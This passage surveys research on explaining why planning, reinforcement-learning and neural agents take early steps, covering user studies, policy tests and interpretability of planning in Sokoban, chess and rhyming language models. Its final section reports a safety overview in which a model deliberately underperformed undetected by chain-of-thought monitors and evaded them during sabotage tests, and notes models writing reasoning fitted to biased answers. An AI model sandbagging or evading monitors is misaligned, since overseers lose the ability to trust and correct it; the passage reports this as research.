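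In his running example, an agent wants coffee. It can get free coffee from the kitchen if it has a staff card, better coffee from a colleague's office if she is in, or expensive coffee from a shop. It picks up its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets the coffee. The card is like the hospital robot's badge, but there is only one step between getting it and using it.

The agent gives six reasons when asked why it fetched its own card: it wants kitchen coffee, it has its own card, a staff card is available, the colleague is not in her office, it prefers its own card to someone else's, and it prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. The program finds these reasons by checking the goals above the action in the tree, the conditions that had to hold, and the options the agent turned down. It does not look ahead for the step that uses the card, so only the goal of getting kitchen coffee indicates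 what the card is for.

If the user asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, the program removes every reason that applies equally to both cards. This leaves two reasons, that the agent has its own card and that it prefers to use it. This answers the question well but no longer mentions coffee, so a user who asked mainly because she didn't see the point of a card still wouldn't know what it was for.

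When the user doesn't name an alternative, the program considers every other action the agent could have started with and keeps any reason that counts against at least one of them. One alternative here was to set off for the shop, so under the paper's definitions the explanation again includes all six reasons, including the wish for kitchen coffee. The shorter explanation therefore depends on the user saying what she expected.

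Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees and compared the lengths of full and contrastive explanations for each action and each possible alternative. Contrastive explanations were shorter, and the difference grew with the length of the full explanation. Once the full explanation had more than about ten reasons, the median length of the contrastive one stayed roughly the same.

Shorter explanations were not always better for readers. Winikoff recruited participants online and analysed 104 responses after removing people who failed attention checks or gave contradictory answers about how much they trusted the system. Each participant saw three scenarios with a pancake-making robot and three with a search-and-rescue drone. One group read full explanations, another contrastive ones, and a third none. At the end, everyone compared the two kinds of explanation side by side.

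People preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios, preferred the full version in two, and had no clear preference in the other two. One scenario where they preferred the full version was about flipping a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation compared using the spatula with throwing the pancake, so it left out that the first side was ready. Winikoff suggests that throwing the pancake was not the alternative people had in mind.

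In the first scenario, the robot started by taking ingredients from the cupboard. The full explanation was that the robot wanted to make pancakes, while the contrastive one was only that the ingredients were at home. People preferred the contrastive explanation, although it left out the purpose of the ingredients. They would already know what ingredients are for, so this preference might not carry over to the badge.

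The results for trust were more consistent. For the pancake robot, median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. Both differences were statistically significant, but neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who got no explanation. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations can reduce confidence.

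Participants also rated how well they understood the system. These ratings were significantly higher for contrastive explanations in only one of the six scenarios (p = 0.041). This is weak evidence, because six independent tests at the 5 per cent level would produce at least one significant result by chance about a quarter of the time. Nobody tested whether participants understood the system as well as they thought. Ratings of the explanations' quality and level of detail showed no significant difference in any scenario.

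### Language models between user and planner

PlanVerb's questions and Bercher and colleagues' answers follow fixed patterns. A large language model can accept questions in the user's own words and phrase the answer to match. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues put language models between the user and the planner and leave the planning to conventional algorithms. The planner computes the answer and the language model only has to pass it on, unlike when a language-model agent is asked for the reasons behind its own steps.

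Their system has four language-model components. One suggests questions, one translates the user's question into a formal one, one translates new goals into temporal logic, and one turns the formal answer back into English. The questions are about conflicts between goals. In their small example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match, but the dinner and the match are both in the evening. If the current plan includes the match and the parent asks how to find time to cook, the algorithm computes that the parent would have to give up the match, and the language model puts that answer into English.

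Fouilhé and colleagues tested the system on a larger version with 19 goals, which conflicted with one another in 224 ways. Each goal had a value, and participants had 15 minutes to find a set of goals that was achievable and worth as much as possible. Of the 131 participants, 66 used the language models and 65 chose from fixed questions and read fixed answers.

| Measure | Language models | Fixed questions and answers |
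|---|---|---|
| Average value of the best plan (maximum 27) | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Participants who reached the maximum | 10 of 66 | 9 of 65 |
| Average time in minutes | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The language models did not lead to significantly better plans, but participants found them more helpful, with significant differences on two questionnaire items. Participants also asked half as many questions, though a single question such as "Can I add any other goals?" could trigger many queries, and the average participant's questions triggered about 42 in total.

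Among people who used the language models, those who asked more questions tended to find better plans (a correlation of 0.33), but the other group showed no such relationship. The conversations may have helped, or people who were more motivated or better at the task may have asked more questions. The experiment assigned people to an interface but didn't control how many questions they asked, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

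A pilot study had shown that lay users often struggled to think of questions, which is also the weakness of argument dialogues. In the main study, 61.7 per cent of the questions came from the system's suggestions. For the hospital plan, a program could, without a language model, suggest questions such as "What is the badge for?" whenever a link has a long span. That would help the nurse who doesn't realize she has missed something.

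The system can misreport the planner at each translation. When Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand, the system had interpreted both the type and the subject correctly in 91. Most of the mistakes were about where to send the question. Sometimes the model asked for unnecessary clarification, and sometimes it treated a new question as a follow-up and passed it straight to the component that writes answers when it should have consulted the algorithm. The second mistake is more worrying because the user then gets an answer that the algorithm hasn't computed. The models were all GPT-4.1-mini, which is small and now dated, so newer ones would probably make fewer such mistakes.

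When the system consults the algorithm, it first tells the user how it has understood the question. It doesn't do this when it treats a question as a follow-up, so the user gets no warning of the more worrying mistake. Fouilhé and colleagues describe no similar check on the answers, and they did not measure whether the last component's summaries were correct. That component may select some of the conflicts that the algorithm found and summarize only those. Fouilhé and colleagues also switched off the translation of new goals for the study so that all participants would work on the same task.

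If someone connected such a system to a program that extracts causal links, the same mistakes could appear in its explanation of the badge. The model might take "Why take the badge first?" as a question about purpose when the nurse was asking about timing. A summary might leave out the lock, which is the part the nurse needs. The model might also invent a plausible link, such as the badge opening the kitchen. A program could catch invented links by asking for the answer as a list of triples and comparing them with the links in the plan. It couldn't identify mistaken omissions this way, because a good short answer also leaves links out.

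### Correct answers, trust and preference

These studies measured quite different things, so their results don't add up to a general finding that explanations work.

| Study | Performance | Trust | Opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canal and colleagues | correct answers about why steps are in the plan | – | ease, confidence, satisfaction |
| Winikoff | – | trust in the pancake robot and the drone | preference, quality, own understanding, whether the system acted rightly |
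| Fouilhé and colleagues | value of the goals achieved | – | difficulty of the task, helpfulness |

Only the PlanVerb survey tested whether people knew the reasons for steps. Fouilhé and colleagues' study couldn't test this because it hid the plans and showed participants only which goals each plan achieved, so they could choose goals well without knowing what any step was for. Krarup and colleagues' 2026 study of differences in plan quality didn't test it either, because its participants wrote explanations and did not read any.

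Trust is an especially poor guide to understanding. In Winikoff's study, people who received no explanation trusted the systems about as much as those who did. He notes that his systems deserved trust, so more trust counted as a good result. If the plan had contained a pointless step, a good explanation should have made people trust it less. Explanations can also improve other kinds of performance without improving understanding. Winikoff cites a study of self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues, in which contrastive explanations did not improve people's understanding but made them better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or a near miss.

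None of these three studies varied the distance between linked steps, so they don't show whether explanations help more with distant links than with close ones. The evidence that distance makes a link hard to see comes from research on stories.

The hospital plan would make this easy to test. If the robot fetches the medicine before the lunch, it still needs ten steps and makes the same two deliveries, but only one step separates the badge from the lock instead of five. An experimenter could give some people the lunch-first plan and others the medicine-first plan, each with or without a sentence about the lock, and ask everyone what the robot needs the badge for. If distance is the problem, people who read the lunch-first plan without the sentence should do worse than people who read the medicine-first plan without it, and adding the sentence should help the lunch-first readers more.

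## Branching policies and reinforcement learning

A fixed list of steps is enough only if every action has one known outcome. When an action can turn out in several ways, a planner can instead return a policy, a rule that gives an action for each state. Sreedharan and colleagues study policies for problems in which the model lists every possible outcome of an action and the robot or person can see which one occurred.

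Their example is a planner that gets someone from home to the office on time. Its policy starts by ordering a dozen donuts. The baker supplies either maple-glazed donuts or strawberry ones with a coupon for a milkshake, and the policy continues differently in each case. The next few actions have no obvious connection with donuts. The person is trying to reach the office car park early enough to find a free space, so she may well conclude that the planner is faulty.

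### Why deleting the action fails

For a fixed plan, a program can test whether a step is needed by deleting it and simulating the rest, but this doesn't work for a policy. Suppose the hospital robot follows a policy whose rule for "in the office without a badge" is to take the badge. If we delete that rule, the robot has no action for its current state and stays in the office. It never reaches the state "in the office with a badge", where another rule would send it to the kitchen.

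The same thing happens with a useless action. If the robot starts by wiping its screen, every later rule applies to a state in which the screen is clean, and the robot never reaches those states without the wiping. Deletion would therefore make almost every action look necessary. Sreedharan and colleagues object that rewriting a plan as a policy can't make an unnecessary step necessary.

They define need through traces instead. A trace is one possible run of the policy, with a particular outcome for each action. An action is required in a state if, for every trace from that state to the goal, deleting the action leaves a sequence that no longer works. If every action has only one outcome, there is a single trace, and the definition agrees with the removal test for fixed plans.

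### Two copies of every fact

A policy can have far too many traces to check one by one, so Sreedharan and colleagues combine them in a single altered planning problem. Each fact f gets a second copy, φ(f). The φ copies keep the policy running, and the original facts track what the actions really support. A program builds and uses the altered problem as follows:

1. Turn each rule "in state s, do a" into an action with the preconditions φ(s) ∪ pre(a). The φ copies must match the state s exactly, and the original facts must satisfy the real preconditions of a.
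2. Let each of these actions change both copies in the same way.
3. Make an exception for the action under test, which changes only the φ copies.
4. Split every action that has several outcomes into one action per outcome, so that the planner can choose the outcome.
5. Start in the state where the action occurs, with both copies in agreement, and look for a plan that makes the original goal fact true.

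If no such plan exists, the action is required. For the hospital robot, the test separates the badge from the clean screen:

| Action under test | φ copy afterwards | Original facts afterwards | Can the robot reach the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| wipe screen | screen clean | screen not clean | yes, because no action requires a clean screen |
| take badge | robot has badge | robot has no badge | no, because it can't unlock the pharmacy |

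The policy keeps running in both rows because the φ copies change as usual. The badge matters only at the lock, where the real precondition is false.

Letting the planner choose the outcomes makes the test very strict. Suppose the robot sometimes finds the pharmacy open, and its policy uses the badge only if the door is locked. The planner can choose the outcome with the open door and fetch the medicine without a badge, so the test does not count the badge as required. But the robot would fail without it whenever the door was locked. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is extremely strong and that a working policy may contain no action that satisfies it. They mention a weaker version, in which an action has to be needed in at least one trace, but leave it for future work. The weaker version would better suit precautions, which a policy that prepares for several outcomes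 is likely to include.

### A chain of landmarks

After the test shows that the donuts are required, the person still wants to know what they are for. The causal links differ from trace to trace. One security guard, Carl, accepts only maple-glazed donuts as a bribe, while another, Jake, accepts a strawberry donut if he also gets a cup of coffee. Listing the links for every trace would soon overwhelm a reader.

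Sreedharan and colleagues therefore build the chain from landmarks, which here are facts that must become true in every trace from the current state to the goal. They keep only landmarks that are preconditions of some action or part of the goal. "Security guard bribed" is a landmark because both branches lead to it, but "has maple-glazed donuts" is not, because the baker may send the other kind.

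To find the first link, the program repeats the two-copy test with each landmark in place of the goal. It selects the earliest landmark that the policy can't reach without the support of the action. To test whether a later landmark depends on an earlier one, it stops every action from making the original copy of the earlier fact true and checks whether the later fact is now unreachable. For the donuts, this gives

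order donuts → security guard bribed → parked in executive spot → in executive elevator → at office.

Each arrow means that the fact on the right can't be reached without what is on the left. The chain doesn't name the guard or the kind of donut, so it holds however the order turns out. It also omits details that matter in only one branch, such as Jake's coffee. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that, for a policy with only one possible trace, their chains correspond to ordinary chains of causal links.

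They add that a required action always has a first link but may have no chain that reaches the goal. This happens if the ward cancels the medicine but the robot's policy still makes it unlock the pharmacy before it delivers lunch. Taking the badge is required because the robot gets stuck at the lock without it. But, as in a fixed plan, the ordinary causal links from the badge now end at the lock.

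The landmark test has a different problem here. If "robot has badge" can't become true, the robot never gets past the lock or delivers the lunch, so by the test's definition the lunch depends on the badge. But the robot needs the badge only because the policy contains a useless action. As with the greedy test for fixed plans, a program would have to remove such actions before applying the test.

### Results on five domains

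Sreedharan and colleagues tried the method on policies for five standard planning domains. They took the first fifteen problems in each and kept those their planner could solve within 30 minutes.

| Domain | Problems | Actions required | Time to test need | Time to find a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator | 15 | 99.8% | 1.3 s | 2.8 s |
| Exploding Blocksworld | 8 | 75.3% | 2.1 s | 3.2 s |
| Tireworld | 15 | 94.4% | 1.3 s | 2.6 s |
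| Zenotravel | 14 | 98.2% | 2.3 s | 4.9 s |
| Triangle Tireworld | 9 | 100% | 81.5 s | 180.5 s |

In four of the domains, a user could get an answer within seconds. The average for Triangle Tireworld comes mostly from its last four problems. In the first five, testing need took 6.7 seconds on average. The main cause of the slowdown seems to be the number of facts, which reached almost 400,000 in the largest problem but stayed below 3,000 in Zenotravel. The program also copied facts that never change, so a more careful implementation should be faster.

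About a quarter of the actions in the Exploding Blocksworld policies were not required. Sreedharan and colleagues take such results as a sign that planners could produce policies with fewer unnecessary actions. Their definition of a required action is strict, though, so some of these actions may be precautions that are needed in some traces. The researchers had not yet tested the explanations on users.

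### Blocking the later action

The two-copy test removes what an early action supplies and keeps the rest of the policy. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez (2025), in *Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, start from the other end. They forbid the later action, let the agent plan again, and see whether it still takes the early one. Their strategic link score is

score = π(a | s) − π′(a | s),

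where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes the early action a in state s, and π′ is the policy it adopts when it can't take the later action.

In one of their mazes, the agent detours to fetch a key that opens a door to a shortcut. Its first two moves go towards the key, and its ninth goes through the door. If they block the door, the agent no longer fetches the key, so the score is high. Blocking an unrelated move doesn't have this effect. If two keys open separate shortcuts, each key is linked only to its own door. If one door needs both keys, the keys are also linked to each other, because neither key is useful without the other.

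The score can distinguish between agents that behave identically for different reasons. In a two-step example, an agent could take a reward of 1 twice. It instead takes 0.5 on the first step, because this leads to a state where it can get 2.5. If it can't get the 2.5, it no longer takes the 0.5, so the score is 1. Under a second set of rewards, the same two actions give 1.5 each. The first action is then worth taking for its own reward, so the score is 0.

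Hüyük and Doshi-Velez also applied the score to simulated drivers, whose collective behaviour follows no explicit plan. The drivers could leave a main road for a motorway at any of ten junctions. When the researchers closed the main road after the last junction, the best response was to leave at the first one. The drivers mostly reacted late, and the share who stayed on the main road fell by 25 percentage points at the ninth junction. The behaviour that someone wants explained may therefore lack a link that would make sense for an ideal planner.

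The method requires an alternative to the blocked action. If the hospital robot must make both deliveries, blocking it from unlocking the pharmacy leaves no solution to compare. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez used only mazes that remained solvable. They also point out that the score can miss an action that makes either of two later actions possible. If the same badge opens two rooms that both hold the medicine, the robot still has a reason to take the badge when one door is blocked.

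### Distal explanations

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy by trial and error, guided by rewards. Many such agents are model-free, meaning they never explicitly learn how their actions change the world. A program therefore has no list of preconditions and effects from which to extract links.

Madumal and colleagues (2020) gave an early answer in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. They explain an action by naming a later action that it makes possible, which they call the distal action. For example, an agent in the strategy game StarCraft II builds barracks so that it can train marines. Psychologists call this pattern an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C.

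Madumal and colleagues based the idea on 240 explanations that 30 people wrote after watching agents play the game. People mentioned the agent's actions and features of the game most often, and references to time came third. Madumal and colleagues treat these as references to future actions. But the category also included remarks such as the agent wanting to train marines "right away", so the count doesn't show exactly how often people named a later action.

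Their program has three parts:

- A decision tree learns to imitate the agent's policy. It shows which features of the situation led to the action.
- A causal graph, drawn by hand, shows which quantities affect which others and through which actions. Its last nodes are the agent's rewards.
- A recurrent neural network, which processes sequences, learns from records of play to predict the distal action.

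The program includes the predicted action in its explanation only if that action lies on the current action's chain in the causal graph. A typical explanation is that the agent trains a marine to enable an attack because it has fewer than the optimal 18 units, and its goal is to destroy enemy units and buildings. The earlier causal explanations mentioned the extra units and the goal but left out the attack.

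This method doesn't test whether an action is needed. The network learns which action on the chain tends to come next, and the graph specifies which actions enable others. If a connection is missing from the graph, the reason for the earlier action is missing too, just as it is when a planning model lacks a precondition. This can happen even if the network predicts the later action correctly.

### What 90 participants could predict

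Madumal and colleagues tested their explanations on 90 people with three scenarios built in StarCraft II. The agent fights an enemy in the first, rescues a missing unit in the second, and builds a series of structures with the participant in the third. Each person saw all three scenarios, one without explanations, one with causal explanations and one with distal explanations. They then watched new situations and chose the next action, four times per scenario.

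| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% correct | 50% or 53% (both figures appear) | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations led to significantly better answers than no explanation in every scenario, but they were significantly better than causal explanations only in the third. In that scenario, people also gave distal explanations the top rating for understanding more often than causal ones (42 per cent against 19).

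Madumal and colleagues don't know why the benefit was so much larger in the third scenario. One possible reason is that participants in the first two scenarios predicted what the agent would do, while in the third they decided what they themselves should do to help it. Someone who has to support an agent's next move gains a lot from an explanation that names that move. The results show that mentioning a later action can help people predict and cooperate, but nobody asked participants what an early action was for, so we don't know whether they could have said.

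### Learning the causal graph

Madumal and colleagues acknowledged that the hand-drawn graph was their method's main weakness, and later researchers have tried to learn the graph from data. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) collect records of trained agents at play and choose a set of features that people can understand, such as the number of barracks or enemy units. For each pair of features, a statistical model estimates how a change in one affects the next change in the other while the remaining features stay the same. The program draws an arrow if at least 97.5 per cent of the estimates lie on the same side of zero.

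In the strategy game MicroRTS, one chain links the agent's barracks to its ranged units, and those units to a fall in the enemy's heavy units. This shows what barracks are good for, but it connects quantities, not individual actions. An expert still has to choose the features, and the arrows can be wrong if an important one is missing. Zhang and colleagues include elapsed game time because the program could otherwise connect things that merely tend to happen at the same stage.

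Across four games, the learned models predicted the agent's actions with 86 to 91 per cent accuracy. They beat two simpler methods in three of the games, but a plain decision tree did better in the fourth. Zhang and colleagues say the graphs approximate the agent's behaviour but don't recover its internal reasoning. In a study, eight experienced players made eight correct predictions out of eight with the causal models and four out of eight without them. Zhang and colleagues call this study exploratory, and it is too small to show how large the benefit is.

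Other agents learn a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and use it to improve their policy. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim et al., 2025) adds a second model, trained to run backwards. If a user expected a different action, this second model generates a picture of the situation in which the agent would have chosen that action.

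Singh and colleagues tested this on 70 people, who watched an agent fail to make coffee in a game because someone had removed, moved or blocked an object. Participants had to identify what had changed, with a 1 in 16 chance of guessing correctly. They got 65 per cent of the answers right with the generated pictures and 27 per cent without them. Such pictures show what an action depends on but not what it will later enable, so they would help more at the locked pharmacy than at the badge. The researchers also made the agents brittle on purpose so that they would fail.

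### How errors in the model reach the explanation

A learned model can produce a wrong explanation in two ways. If the agent uses the model to choose its actions, an explanation based on that model may correctly describe why the agent acted but be wrong about the world. For example, a robot that wrongly predicts a locked door takes the badge "to unlock the pharmacy". That is its actual reason, even though the door is open. If the model only imitates the agent and isn't used to choose its actions, the explanation can also be wrong about why the agent acted. The decision trees of Madumal and colleagues predicted the agent's action correctly 97 per cent of the time in StarCraft II but only 68 per cent for a simulated walking robot.

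An agent's success is not evidence that its model is right. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) reports that, in experiments with three kinds of world model, agents could earn high rewards even though their models did not represent the dynamics faithfully. An accurate model matters for explaining why an early step is needed because the explanation depends on what would have happened without that step. A robot that always takes the badge never arrives at the pharmacy without it, so its records can't show whether the door would have opened without the badge.

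Hüyük and Doshi-Velez inferred strategic links from an agent's recorded behaviour, and the scores became more accurate as the agent's choices varied more. Singh and colleagues warn that world models tend to lose information about how the world responds in situations that don't matter directly for the policy, and these may be the situations a user asks about.

Errors can also grow with the distance between cause and effect. *Recovered or Memorized?* (2026) compares a pendulum simulation with a learned model after a small change to the model's internal state. It scales the error so that a model predicting no response scores 1. The average error was about 1 after 5 time steps, between 1.4 and 1.6 after 10, and around 2 after 25. The result depends on how the researchers made the change, so it doesn't prove that the model had learned nothing useful. But a model this unreliable after 25 steps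 would be a poor basis for explaining an action whose effect appears that late.

A small error in a learned model can reverse the answer to a contrastive question. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) gives an example with two possible first actions. The first succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the second 49 per cent, but the learned model estimates 51 per cent for the second. An explanation based on this model would recommend the worse action, even though the estimate is off by only two percentage points.

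The two-copy test is sensitive to a different error, in which a learned model gives a small probability to an outcome that can't happen. Sreedharan and colleagues propose applying the test to reinforcement learning by treating every outcome with a probability above zero as possible. Suppose a learned model gives a 0.1 per cent chance that a locked pharmacy will be open when the robot arrives, and the policy has a rule for that state. The planner can then choose this outcome and reach the goal without the badge, so the test would wrongly indicate that the badge isn't required. Ignoring very unlikely outcomes would prevent this mistake, but it would also exclude real but rare outcomes.

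## Neural networks and language-model agents

A program can run simulations with even an inaccurate world model, but many neural networks choose actions without one. A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers, called activations, through a series of layers. A network controlling the hospital robot could receive a camera image and output "take badge". It would contain no action model or written plan that a program could search to find the step that uses the badge.

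The usual ways of explaining a network's output don't fill this gap. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, a 2026 AAAI paper, Baier, Keane and colleagues discuss feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input influenced a choice. For the robot, it might highlight the badge on the desk, but it wouldn't show how taking the badge contributes to a long-term goal. Baier and colleagues argue that research on explainable AI has concentrated too much on single decisions, such as classifying an image. They want researchers to treat explaining a series of related decisions as one general problem instead of splitting it among planning, reinforcement learning and robotics. They think every method from one of these areas could in principle work in the others.

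Causal links can describe any series of actions, but the methods for extracting them need the facts that each step requires and supplies. For a neural network, researchers have to recover those facts or find a substitute. They can look inside the network for representations of later steps, ask it for its reasons if it produces language, or reconstruct the links from a record of its actions.

### Planned routes in Sokoban

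Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game without an explicit world model. It played on eight-by-eight boards with four boxes.

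They used linear probes, simple classifiers that each predict one piece of information from a network's activations, to test whether the network represented its later moves in advance. For each square, one probe predicted which side the player would next enter it from, if ever, and another predicted which direction a box would next leave it in. Both were far more accurate using the network's activations than using only the board, so the network must have computed much of this information itself. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

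A probe can also find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues altered the activations to see whether the network's behavior changed. They built 400 levels, each with a short route and a long one. In 200 levels the routes were for walking to the boxes, and in the other 200 they were for pushing a box. The network normally chose the short route. The researchers added the pattern that the probe had learned for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. As a baseline, they added random patterns of similar strength. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route.

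| Altered layer | Walking, learned pattern | Walking, random pattern | Pushing, learned pattern | Pushing, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These results are good evidence that the network uses the represented route. They are weaker evidence that an early move depends on a particular later one, because one of the added patterns directly encourages the first move of the long route and the researchers repeated the "never" pattern at every step. A stricter test would alter only the far end of the route and check whether the first move changes.

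In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a network of the same type in more detail. They found that it stores planned moves in channels, each with one number for every square of the board. A high number in a "push right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The network builds paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and negative numbers at obstacles prune paths that don't work.

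Some channels predict moves more than ten steps ahead. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second move until the first box has passed. A short-term channel then takes over. The robot's badge creates a similar problem, because the reason for an early step has to be retained through several steps that serve another purpose.

To test whether this storage matters, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the channels had carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute them from the current board. Doing this to the 59 channels that hold paths lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing it to the other 37 lowered the share by 10.5 per cent, compared with 41.3 per cent for a random 37 of the path channels. The network therefore relies on plans it formed earlier. But this test erases whole channels, and in their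 more targeted interventions the researchers measured only whether the next action changed, so neither result links one early push to the later push it makes possible.

### Look-ahead in chess

Experiments on chess come closer to testing such a link. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Researchers have studied the network alone, which can propose a move without searching. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reported that a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy.

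It also reported that the activations on the square where that later move would end were unusually important for the network's current choice. This finding comes from activation patching, in which a researcher runs the network on a chess position and on a slightly altered version where a different move is best, then copies the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run. If the network becomes much less likely to choose the right first move, that square held information the network was using.

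Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves, so the seventh is the player's own fourth. Probes became less accurate with distance, and for the seventh move they were only modestly more accurate than probes on a random network. The importance of the fifth move depended on the type of position. It was high when the fourth move, made by the opponent, landed on the same square as the third and the fifth landed elsewhere, but it almost disappeared when the fourth and fifth both landed on a new square.

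Patching changes the activations for a square that matters later and measures the effect on the first move. This tests for the kind of dependence that an explanation of an early step needs. The test is imperfect because the activations for a square also describe what stands there now. The dependence it finds also spans at most a few moves.

Even a real look-ahead mechanism may not determine what the network does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which the correct first move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. The signs of look-ahead were still present in these puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. The network also estimates who will win, and in 97 per cent of these puzzles its estimate was more favourable after the correct move than after the move it chose.

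The last layers had shifted towards safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to counteract this, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. A program that explained the network's move by citing the winning sequence found inside the network would be wrong on every forgotten puzzle. The error is easy to notice in these puzzles because the network plays a different move. It would be harder to notice if a preference for safe play happened to favour the same move as the look-ahead.

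### Language models that prepare a rhyme

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Sometimes an early token makes sense only because of a later one. In "someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant".

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for saying that a model plans internally. First, the model must have a representation of a later word that causes it to write that word, which they call forward planning. Second, the same representation must cause it to write earlier words that prepare for the later one. They call this backward planning, and it is the one that could explain an early step.

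The study tested five Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Only the largest reliably chose "an" where it was correct. Switching off the features for "accountant" made models that had succeeded less likely to write "an". Multiplying those features by five in models that had failed made "an" much more likely. This is clear evidence that the later word influences the earlier one, but the experiment covers only adjacent words.

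Rhyming couplets test planning over a longer distance, because the second line has to end in a rhyme and a good line leads up to its last word. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, they calculated the average difference in activations between first lines ending in one rhyme and first lines ending in the other. They then steered the models by adding this difference to the activations at a single token near the end of the first line.

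In one example, the first line ended in "brick" and the model tended to end the second with "every trick". When Maar and colleagues steered it towards words like "pain", it tended to end the line with "sun and rain" instead. The steering changed the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. To test whether those words prepared for the rhyme, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete what was left. It produced the intended rhyme about as often for steered lines as for unsteered ones. For unsteered lines, the rate was above chance in all 23 models.

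Hanna and Ameisen reached a less favourable conclusion about couplets. Steering changed the rhyme in their larger models about 40 per cent of the time, and it also changed the words before the rhyme. But when they kept steering towards the new rhyme, the model was as likely to produce it after the old words as after the new ones, so the new words didn't seem to prepare for it. They concluded that even their largest model rarely plans several tokens ahead.

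Both groups tested Qwen-3 models, so the choice of models isn't the only reason their results differ. Maar and colleagues hid the first line during their final test, while Hanna and Ameisen left it in view and continued to steer. A strong signal from the first line could mask a small contribution from the words in between, which may explain part of the disagreement. If so, the preparation is real but weak, and the model can usually produce its rhyme without it.

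Ma and Rui (2026) show in *Where's the Plan?* that finding information about a later word in a model's activations isn't enough to establish that the model uses it. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, a probe could read information about a couplet's coming rhyme at the line break, on average eight tokens before the rhyme. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval 48 to 78, from only five pairs of prompts). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect. Those models instead used the rhyming word in the first line when producing the rhyme.

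A probe could likewise find "unlock pharmacy" in the activations of a robot's network while the robot takes the badge, even if the robot would take the badge without that representation. To show that the badge step depends on the representation, researchers would have to change the representation and see whether the step changes. The rhyme experiments also cover only about one line of verse, in models much smaller than the most capable ones. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning improves with model size, so their results don't set a limit for larger models.

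### Asking the agent for its reasons

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions such as running commands, editing files and searching the web. Many of these models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. If the text before an early step reads "save the current output so that I can compare it later", the reader learns the purpose long before the comparison happens. But the agent has no separate planner to compute the correct reason.

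The stated reason may also differ from what determined the step. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers biased models towards wrong answers, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified those answers. Later work found the same problem in newer models trained to reason. Maar and colleagues interpret this as internal planning, in which the model settles on an answer early and writes the reasoning to lead up to it. If so, the reasoning appears to produce the answer but was written to fit it, like the words before a planned rhyme.

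Developers also use the chain of thought to monitor models for harmful behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than the company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can control its chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as describing a "substantial decrease".

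OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, and in its other tests Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety rules. The results therefore don't measure how often a cooperative agent would answer wrongly when asked about a puzzling step. But they show that a chain of thought can omit what a reader most needs to know, so if it gives no reason for a step, that is only weak evidence that the model had none.

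Astra also uses a looped Transformer, which sends activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it writes anything. Several alarmed safety experts told Fortune (2026) they feared that other companies would adopt the technique and take it further, until people could no longer read AI models' reasoning steps. They were not necessarily alarmed that the design made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. If people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps, they would have to work out the purpose of an early step from the model's internals or its actions.

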